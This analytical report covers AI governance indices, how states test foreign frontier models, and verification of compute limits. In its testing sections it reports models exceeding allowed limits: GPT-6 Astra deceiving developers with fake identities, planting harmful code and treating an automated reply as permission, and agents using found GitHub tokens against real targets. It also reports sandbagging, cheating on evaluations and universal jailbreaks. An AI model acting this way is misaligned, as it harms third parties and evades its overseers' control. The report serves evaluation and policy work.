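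The results for the lower group are based on three countries. A dimension with four indicators therefore has 12 assessments for the group, and changing one grade moves the group's share by more than eight percentage points. One of the three countries is India, which hosted this year's global AI summit and is hardly typical of poorer countries. If the sample had included a country such as Malawi or Bangladesh instead, the group might well have scored lower. The finding that rich countries are ahead is much more reliable, because it compares 13 countries with 11 others and agrees with other indices.

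### What an S or an A leaves open

These grades describe a country as a whole, including its companies, rather than its government alone. Several questions concern whether "domestic actors" have published tests, transparency reports or details of access controls, and the sources include documents that companies issue with their models. The United States can therefore get credit for what OpenAI or Anthropic publishes, and China for what its developers publish. A country without a frontier developer has to rely more on its public bodies and universities. A good grade for a country that hosts developers is only weak evidence that the state could check what those developers report.

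None of the 130 questions covers whether a country's evaluators have more access to a model than the public does. A country could get an A for adversarial testing by attacking open-weight models, testing agents built on them and publishing both sets of results. That work takes real skill, but it would not show that the country could examine a new model from a Californian developer before its release.

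The index also records whether something exists more often than how good it is. A joint exercise counts the same whether it exposed serious gaps or was a formality. A national safety institute counts even if it cannot act on its findings, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they compared can. Governments may also test models in secret, which an index of public evidence would miss, but probably only a few large states do so. On balance, the 34% for technical safety and evaluation is more likely to overstate than understate the share of countries that could examine a frontier model themselves.

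### Keeping wealth out of the policy score

An index that combines the strength of a country's rules with its technical resources can rate a country with weak rules and a large technology sector as highly as one with strong rules and few engineers. To avoid this, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores only what a government's official documents provide. It describes computing power, the economy and the workforce separately, as conditions that make a policy easier or harder to carry out, so a country gets no points for being rich. Institutional capacity counts toward the score only as far as the documents provide for it, for instance through a clear mandate, staff and stable funding.

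The framework covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. Evaluators first fix a date and list every law, strategy, budget and guidance document they will consider, so that nobody can add a favorable one later. They then score the whole collection on 25 criteria in five categories, with each criterion divided into sub-criteria. The scale runs from 1 (nothing relevant exists) through 2 (vague), 3 (partial) and 4 (clear) to 5 (fully specified).

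If the evaluators cannot tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because they cannot find a reliable translation, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. They also report how much of the framework they could score. This is fairer than the World Internet Conference's method, which grades a country as if an arrangement did not exist when the country has published it in an obscure place or on a website that foreign researchers cannot open.

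Legal force is one of the sub-criteria. Judged only by their main AI-specific instruments, the EU and South Korea would get a 5 because their AI acts are binding, and Singapore would get a 2 because its framework is voluntary. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that the lower score does not make Singapore's policy worse, since its guidance may describe a safe practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute does. Japan is harder to score because its AI act is a statute but contains no fines for companies.

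The scores are then combined into a total, which can hide the index-maker's priorities. By default, each of the five categories here has a weight of 20%, but feasibility has six criteria and individual rights has four. Enforceability therefore counts for 3.3% of the total score and privacy for 5%, although nobody decided that privacy matters 50% more. Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and there is no reason to think it is.

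For these reasons, Prabhakar and colleagues advise reading the category results before the total. They also want two people to score each country independently and to publish how closely their scores matched before any discussion. The World Internet Conference reports that researchers reviewed its evidence, but its description of the method includes no such measure. Prabhakar and colleagues' framework is still a proposal, and nobody has yet applied it to a country's complete set of documents. Its scores would also show only how well a policy is written, not how well it works.

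### Types instead of ranks

Other indices cover many more countries but measure things less closely related to oversight. For example, Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index covers 195 governments, but it measures whether a government can use AI for public benefit, not whether it can supervise the companies that make it.

Two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai use this index and others, but reject ranking as a way of understanding poorer countries. A ranking implies that every country is running the same race, Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, argue. They start instead from what they call a "quadruple asymmetry", four inequalities that limit what these countries can do:

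- **Infrastructure.** All of Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American number. Many governments need a reliable electricity supply before they can think about hosting AI.
- **Capital and models.** Investment and model development are concentrated in a few countries and firms. Open-weight models help, but running and adapting them still takes chips and staff.
- **Rules from abroad.** The EU spreads its rules through access to its market, the United States through cloud services, standards and chip controls, and China through infrastructure, open models and cooperation programmes. A regulator that borrows from all three has to make the pieces fit.
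- **Multilateral influence.** Poorer countries have most say in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions bind nobody, and least in technical standards bodies and export-control arrangements.

The last inequality is relevant to the fourteen countries with stable international participation, because attending a forum is a poor measure of influence over its decisions.

Cai and Guan then sort countries by what they can do and what they want. Their scheme has no category for high capability because, in their view, no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in every area.

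| Type | Capability | Typical approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Treat AI governance as part of development policy | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Use non-binding regional guidance to keep options open between foreign rulebooks | Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high | Write their own rules, build their own computing capacity | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates |
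| External-embedding | Weak | Adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies | Fiji, Costa Rica, Uruguay |

A single score would hide how uneven Rwanda's readiness is. In 2023 it became the first African country to adopt a dedicated AI policy, yet it has about three data centres, and only 32% of its people are online. It would rank much higher on an index of laws and strategies than on an index of infrastructure. Rwanda needs electricity, computing and trained regulators more than another strategy, whereas a sovereignty-shaping country may need partners who will accept its rules.

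The classification is less convincing for borderline countries. Uruguay counts as a country with weak capability, although it ranks 55th in the Oxford Insights index and 92% of its people are online. Mexico, which ranks 77th with 83% online, is in the sovereignty-shaping group. Cai and Guan could reply that the types describe strategies and, as they admit, that many countries straddle them. But "weak" describes capability, and on these two measures it fits Mexico better. Cai and Guan seem to have given more weight to market size and their own reading of a country's ambitions than to the table of indicators.

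Some of the indicators are also crude. In the same data, China has around 369 data centres, while Germany and Britain have about 500 each, so the number of data centres is a bad guide to how many AI chips they contain.

### Do the indices measure different things?

Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues give a reason to doubt that high scores on several indices are independent evidence of a country's readiness. In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (*Frontiers in Political Science*, July 2026), they compared the 2023 Oxford Insights index with the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness, the UN's index of digital government, the number of broadband subscriptions and a composite they built from Stanford's AI data.

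Countries that score high on one of the five measures tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when measures are strongly correlated, was 0.93, which for five measures corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs. A single underlying factor explained about 76% of the variation between countries. The researchers call this factor latent capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions a state could draw on to use or govern AI.

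Part of this agreement arises because several of the indices include the same components, such as internet infrastructure and education, an overlap the paper acknowledges. The common factor may be little more than how modern and well run a state is. That helps in judging whether a country could set up a testing institute, but it isn't evidence that the country has one.

General readiness scores are a poor measure of power over frontier AI. In the 2023 data, China scored about 70 out of 100, below the Netherlands (74.5) and Finland (77.4), even though China trains frontier models and Finland does not. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues explain that China loses points partly on governance transparency, and warn that many well-prepared countries depend on chips and cloud services that a few firms and governments control.

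They also tested whether countries that improved their readiness then improved their digital government more than expected, using data from 2019 to 2023 and about 177 countries in the main model. They ran a similar test on the years before and after a country's first national AI strategy. Both effects were small and statistically uncertain. Five years is a short time and digital government is a rough stand-in for international influence, so strategies may still bring results later. For now, a new strategy is not good evidence that a government is about to become more capable.

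### Who makes an index, and who uses it

Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the World Internet Conference programme with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese universities and institutes and from the organisation itself. The experts and contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as the British Standards Institution, the French group SaferAI and Smart Africa, but none from American frontier developers. Chinese model developers thus contributed to a report that assesses China's governance, and the organisation recommends itself as one of the places where countries could cooperate.

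None of this shows that anyone improperly altered a grade, and the published criteria make the grades easier to challenge than those of many indices. The makers are more likely to have influenced the results through their choice of questions. For instance, a country without a scheme for registering AI systems or algorithms cannot get more than a C for tracking the systems in use. Cai and Guan describe registration in advance as a central part of China's own approach. Registration is reasonable to count, but a country that relies on liability after harm occurs would have chosen a different criterion. The Oxford Insights index also favours a particular approach to government, since it gives credit for openness.

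The World Internet Conference says its assessment is not a ranking. The assessment gives no overall scores and lists countries alphabetically within income groups, but it charts their results on the 22 indicators, so readers can still compile a ranking. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues warn against using readiness scores to exclude countries from standards bodies or to decide who gets finance.

That temptation could easily arise with model access. The Call for Control leaves open who counts as a "qualified" evaluator, and a table of grades would be a convenient but bad way to decide, because a country with a low grade for testing would lose the chance to gain the experience that could raise it. The 130 questions are more useful than the grades. Kenya was not in the sample, but a ministry in Nairobi could still go through the questions and, if it found that there was no official channel for reporting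 AI incidents, set one up.

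## Testing models built in another country

Very few states have examined a frontier model before a foreign company released it, and the readiness indices do not record which states have. Britain is the best-documented case. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the first state body of its kind and moved into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026. Most of the frontier models it tests come from American companies. AISI describes its work with two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, as voluntary.

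### What the British institute has found

In late 2024 the British AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025 AISI examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, a tendency to act against what its developers or users intend.

That December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its first two years. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model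 generations.

The main published tests of 2026 were about cyberattacks. Several used a range, which is a simulated computer network built for practising them.

| Published | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | "The Last Ones", a company network without active defenders | Took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts |
| July | Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model | Cyber tests run jointly with the US institute | Behind the leading closed American models |
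| September | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Simulated security work with limits on what the model might attack | Completed a forbidden attack in 29.2% of runs |
| December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | "Zero Energy", a hardened company network | Took control of the target in all 23 completed runs |

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyberattack test with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the test soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so the ability was not limited to one company's models.

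The September test examined conduct as well as skill. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and slipped harmful code into simulated open-source projects. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the victim installs software that has already been tampered with. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still carried out these attacks occasionally after the testers made the limits in its instructions explicit.

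### Getting access

An evaluator first has to get hold of the model, and the kind of access determines which questions a test can answer.

| What the evaluator gets | What it allows | British example |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Checking what ordinary users can make the model do | Asking AI systems whether they are human |
| A version before release | Finding a problem while the developer can still fix it | Claude Opus 4.5 |
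| A version without safeguards | Measuring what the model can do once someone gets past them | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
| The model's written reasoning | Noticing why it acted, or that it suspected a test | GPT-6 Astra in September |
| The developer's internal safety systems | Checking how the company watches its own agents | Attacks on frontier companies' monitors |
| Downloadable parameters | Running, retraining and taking apart the model | Kimi K3 |

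These kinds of access cannot be ranked from least to most, because an evaluator may get an unreleased model with all its safeguards in place, or an old one without any. The developer and its home government can control every kind of access except access to published parameters, which neither can take back.

AISI needed OpenAI's consent to run its tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI supplied the model before release, with its cyber classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous activity) switched off. Testing through a public account would mostly have measured the classifiers. The testers could also read the model's reasoning, which gave them information that its actions alone would not have. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that it sometimes treated this as approval even when it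 had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

An institute that wants such access needs lawyers to negotiate the terms, vetted staff, and computers secure enough to hold an unreleased product. A developer has good reason to refuse an institute that lacks them. Even a trusted institute gives up some independence in exchange for access, because the company chooses which version is tested and when, and the institute will want to test the next model too. AISI has published unflattering results about both OpenAI and Anthropic despite this pressure, but outsiders can't tell whether it has softened any of its findings.

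### Choosing a risk and building the test

Evaluators have to test a model for specific capabilities, such as taking over a company's network without human help, because no test covers danger in general. They also need people who know how real attackers work. For biological or chemical weapons, those people must be specialists who can handle information too dangerous to publish.

A developer's description of a model is a poor guide to what to test for. According to The Decoder, AISI thinks that models increasingly become skilled at cyberattacks without being trained for it, as they get better at programming and more autonomous. A small institute can't test for every possibility. Britain works on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, loss of control, and persuasion, among other things, but a state with less money might reasonably start with fraud.

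The simplest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI has 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These tasks are easy to score, but each tests only one skill, and a real attacker has to combine many skills across several machines.

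Zero Energy comes closer to a real attack. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate account systems for its corporate, management and research networks. The model starts without a login, on a machine that can reach the network. It has to recover the scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator, and the builders planted no route for it to find. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

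Even so, the builders misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A less experienced team might have missed this and reported a more impressive attack than the one that took place.

Tests also have to stay secret. If the tasks leak into a model's training data, a high score may only mean that the model memorized the answers. This makes it harder for states to share tests, because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

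### Drawing out what the model can do

A model's first attempt usually understates its ability. Evaluators therefore try different instructions, give the model tools, and connect it to software that lets it work through a long task by itself. This process, called elicitation, requires enough compute for each attempt to finish and engineers who know the current models well.

AISI used to stop many of its cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens. It gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million on a cyber test called The Last Ones, and the model was still making progress near that limit. An institute that could only afford 2.5 million tokens could have tested the same model honestly and concluded that it was much less dangerous.

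Repeating each test is just as important. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Ten failures shouldn't reassure a government, because an attacker could make a hundred attempts.

A model's own behaviour can also distort a test. Some models may sandbag, which means deliberately performing below their ability, and AISI has compared ten methods of detecting this. Others cheat by reaching the goal in a way the task was not meant to allow. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Because sandbagging can lower a score and cheating can inflate it, someone has to go through the record of what the model did, which can fill thousands of pages for one long run. Software can help search the record, but a person still has to decide whether an unexpected shortcut was cheating or the kind of ingenuity the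 test was meant to measure.

### Running the test safely

Even a poor country could afford the model output needed for these tests. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the first model's twelve runs cost roughly $2,000 and the second's eleven completed runs about $4,700. The larger expense is paying the specialists who spent months building the range and the engineers who keep the model inside it.

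On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) failed to stop agents it was testing from acting against real people and organisations. This happened in ten of 122 attempts at one cybersecurity challenge, made by several models with access to the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for some, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found access tokens for the software platform GitHub that another agent had left behind, and used them to try to recover accounts.

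AISI has since changed its security arrangements, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. It was already an experienced and careful tester. In April it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its own research platform to see what the agent could learn. The agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. A new institute elsewhere would be testing the same models with fewer engineers, and a mistake could hurt people who didn't know about the test.

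A state that tests models built in another country could also lose access to them. After the incidents at AISI and at Irregular, a private testing firm, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing and concentrate on higher-risk evaluations.

### Comparing the model with people

A model's test score means little to a minister without a human comparison. AISI estimates, based on specialists' judgement, that The Last Ones would take a human 20 hours. Timing professionals on the range would be more reliable, but good penetration testers are expensive and a network takeover takes days of their time.

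The institute also estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. These estimates depend on the human times assigned to the tasks, so an institute without access to experienced professionals would get both the individual scores and the trend wrong.

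How much a model helps a person is also different from what it can do alone. To measure that help, evaluators have to give the model to one group, withhold it from a comparable group and compare their results. AISI did not do this on Zero Energy, so the December result does not directly show how much Astra would help a mediocre criminal who used it as an assistant, which is perhaps the likelier danger.

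### Reading the result

Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts on Zero Energy are much stronger evidence, and the same method gives a lower bound of about 74%. These intervals account only for chance, not for how closely the test range resembles a real network.

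The simulated network differed in some ways from that of a hardened organisation. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team was watching or responding. The testers had turned off an important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

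Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the scores as a minimum, because better tools or a human guide could improve them. The tests therefore overstate the threat in some ways and understate it in others. The safest conclusion is that a company with ordinary, unmonitored defences is now exposed, which is reason enough for a government to act.

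The September result has a different weakness. Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. If so, it might have broken the rules only because it believed nothing was real, or it might have been more careful because it suspected it was being tested. AISI considers it possible that the model would try the same thing outside a simulation, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

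Published scores can also shift without any change in the model. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level tasks. It later reported scores of 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5 on the expert tasks of its advanced suite. The difference between the two models is under three points, less than the change of more than four points in Mythos Preview's own score, so it is no reason to call one model more dangerous than the other.

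### Who hears the result, and when

A test result has to reach someone who can fix the model, protect the people it might harm or change the law. In Britain, AISI passed the Zero Energy findings to the prime minister before publishing them on 1 December. The NCSC issued advice based on them the same day. The NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and take old systems offline if they cannot update or monitor them. Any ministry in the world can use this advice for free.

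The timing was less good, because GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on general sale two weeks earlier, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests. That may well be true, but the public still had no independent account of the model's underlying ability when it went on sale, and Britain depended on OpenAI's judgement of whether the safeguards were enough.

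The same week, millions of British benefit claimants still could not use many online services after an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. A government can have the world's most experienced model testers and still run vulnerable systems, because the people who secure a benefits office work in a different part of government with a separate budget.

### Why the tests wear out

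AISI spent five months on the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test that every new model passes can no longer show which model is more capable or how fast the danger is growing. The same had already happened with easier tasks. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview completed about three-quarters of them.

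Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the next version of the simulation will have stronger isolation and two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. It should eventually also include defenders who respond, which requires people working in shifts or another AI system that somebody has to build and test first.

Harder tests that current models cannot fully solve still exist elsewhere. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. At this rate of improvement, the suite has room to measure the next model or two, but not many more.

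Running the tests is also getting more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of running frontier benchmarks has risen, even though the price of reaching any fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. Newer models can repeat last year's results for less, but the tasks that still challenge them are longer and use more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, was cheaper than its predecessor on Zero Energy, but its median run still used 73 million tokens, nearly thirty times AISI's old limit. An institute that is a year behind can test cheaply, but one that keeps up with the frontier has to pay the higher price and rebuild the test each time.

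### Which other states have a testing body

Nine jurisdictions outside the United States and China have set up or announced a dedicated national or regional body for AI safety testing. The last two columns compare them with the September Call for Control and the Paris Call of November 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Signed in September | Signed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced 2025 | Yes | No |
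| Britain | AI Security Institute, 2023 | No | Yes |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| European Union | AI Office, 2024 | Yes, through the Commission's president | No |
| France | INESIA, 2025 | No | Yes |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced 2025 | No | No |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Yes | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | No | No |

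Of the 20 countries on the President of the Republic of Finland's list of September signatories, only Australia, Canada and Singapore have an institute of their own. Another eight are EU members and can turn to the AI Office, which has legal powers that the British institute lacks. The remaining nine are Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya has joined the international network of institutes but has not announced one of its own, and Norway hopes to learn from Britain's. So more than half of the governments that called for independent evaluation have a national or shared body that could take part, though few could evaluate models themselves.

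This count is generous, because some of these bodies may do little frontier testing. India's institute works mainly through universities and other partners, and several others concentrate on standards and guidance. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pointed to the Japanese institute's expertise in statements after the remote meeting on the Paris Call, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). However, Britain and the United States have the clearest published record of testing models before release. The American body changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026.

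Britain has signed a partnership with Australia's institute and a joint statement with Germany. Partners can share testing methods quickly under such agreements, but each partner still needs a company's permission to access its model.

### Who could use and test models in 2026

The American order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's advanced models in June covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the European AI Forum's press release *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026). By 28 July, however, the British institute was running agents based on Mythos 5, so Britain had either kept its access or regained it within about six weeks. A state without Britain's record and connections would have had less reason to expect the same.

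Only two of the countries that signed the September Call, Canada and Germany, belong to the G7. News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that the group's leaders discussed the "trusted partners" scheme days after the order. The other 18 signatory countries would have to accept a definition of "trusted" that they had no part in writing.

Companies also ration access, and they have a serious argument for it. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at its Critical threshold for cyber capability, meaning that with suitable tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in the company's own tests, the model built an attack that began when a browser opened a file and ended with commands running on the underlying machine. Giving twenty government laboratories a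 version without safeguards would create twenty more places from which it could be stolen.

That is a good reason to keep the number of sites small and their security high, but a weaker reason to let the developer choose the evaluators, since the developer has an interest in the result. Evaluators could instead work on site, using the developer's own secure machines, so that no copy of the model has to leave.

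In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded examiners could see dangerous behaviour during training, long before there is a version to send to London. But the pledges are voluntary and give no foreign government the right to place an examiner. An examiner from Nairobi would still need the company's invitation, an American visa and the freedom to report her findings home.

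### What a state can test without permission

Open-weight models are the best starting point, because an institute can remove their safeguards and repeat a test as often as it likes. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The estimate covers only cyber ability, and the lag in biology or persuasion could differ.

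If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with GPT-6.2 Astra's skills will appear between March and June 2027. Nobody will be able to monitor who runs it, or restore its safeguards once people remove them. The British result of December therefore gives a state without access to the closed model several months' warning. Its institute could use that time to build a range that resembles the country's hospitals or power companies, and then test the open model when it arrives.

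Such an institute can also test whether a safeguard survives tampering. AISI's researchers did this in October with open-weight protein models whose makers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but it did not necessarily hold up after further training. Another laboratory could do similar work on rented chips without the developers' permission, though it would need biologists and a secure place to keep the results.

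Anyone with an account can use a released product, so evaluators can check whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, gives sound medical advice or discloses that it is a machine. They can't see what causes a refusal, and the company may change the model without telling them or suspend their account for repeatedly requesting attack code. A finding can still be useful if they record the date, the version and the exact wording, because a regulator can then ask the company to explain it.

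A state without privileged access has its clearest advantage in testing models in local languages. RealityTest, from Britain's AISI, checks whether AI systems disclose what they are, and covers five languages in text and speech. That leaves out most of the languages in which people use these products, and a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with it in Swahili or Latvian. Kenya has plenty of people who can write a convincing scam message in Swahili and judge whether a model's version would fool people they know. It would be hard to find as many in London or San Francisco. Kenyan testers could run their tests on Inspect, AISI's testing software, which has been free to download since 2024.

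## Checking compliance with international limits

Testing a model can show what it will do, but not whether its developer has kept a promise, such as not to train anything larger until outsiders have examined the current version. Checking such promises is called verification, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance.

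Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until independent experts have tested its predecessor. An evaluator would test the predecessor for dangerous abilities. A verifier would have to establish that each declared training run stayed below the limit, that the tested model is the one in use, and that nobody carried out a larger run somewhere else. The last is the hardest to establish because it requires proving that something did not happen.

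Checking compliance overlaps with testing models when a rule requires a model to pass a test, because someone then has to confirm that the reported result is real. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that perfect compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer.

Verifiers also have to plan for states that don't cooperate, whereas Britain's evaluators work with companies that have agreed to be tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a state might spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and billions more on hiding it.

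No international agreement limits the training of frontier models yet, so researchers mostly ask what states could check if one did. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort could change this. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

### The main methods

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide compliance checking into preventing forbidden uses of known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding chips that are already hidden. They compare eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and five include protection for whistleblowers.

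| Method | What the verifier observes | What it could reveal | Readiness | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of training runs | Reports, and later the code and data | A false account of a known run | Voluntary reports exist, but no world body can demand full ones | Developers' home states; a neutral office to hold the files |
| Chip accounting | Factory output, sales, shipments | Chips missing from declared sites | Researchers can trace most owners but few locations | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, the United States |
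| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Large undeclared sites | Works above roughly 10 megawatts | Any state that can take or buy images |
| Inspection | Chips, wiring, seals | Extra or altered hardware | Possible now, but labour-intensive | Any state with data-centre engineers |
| Power monitoring | Electric current | Training disguised as other work | Measured on single chips, simulated for whole sites | Instrument makers and university laboratories |
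| Checks built into chips | Logs and certificates of the code that ran | Which program used which data | In commercial use, but doubtful against a major power | Mainly the United States and China |
| Devices beside the chips | Network traffic | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Mostly designs | States with older chip factories |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Testimony | Hidden projects, false records | Ready, with uncertain results | Any state that can protect a witness |

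### Declarations and chip counts

An agreement would probably start with declarations. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential hardware report for each data centre, listing its chips, memory, networking and cooling. The paper considers this hard to achieve soon because no central authority can require it. Voluntary reporting is easier, since developers already publish documents describing each model's abilities and risks.

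A verifier could check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During the run, the developer would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that tie the developer to specific data without revealing it. Later the developer would hand over the code and data in a secure place. The verifier would confirm that they match the commitments, rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. A developer might design code and data to pass a partial rerun, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved weakness. The method also can't detect undeclared runs.

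Chip accounting is meant to close that gap, and smaller states matter more here. The supply chain depends on TSMC in Taiwan and on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It also depends on three producers of the necessary memory, two of them South Korean. These companies' records could show how many AI chips exist and who first bought them.

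Finding out where the chips went is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company, but had linked only 15% of the total to specific buildings. That search covered only large sites and relied on public sources, so governments could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing.

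### Looking for hidden sites

States can search for those chips by satellite without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One open-source program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that a state could disguise even a larger site.

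That detection limit is uncomfortably high. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. A patient government could break the imagined training limit at a site that satellites might barely detect. It could also divide the work among several smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will lose little efficiency, which they intend as a pessimistic starting point.

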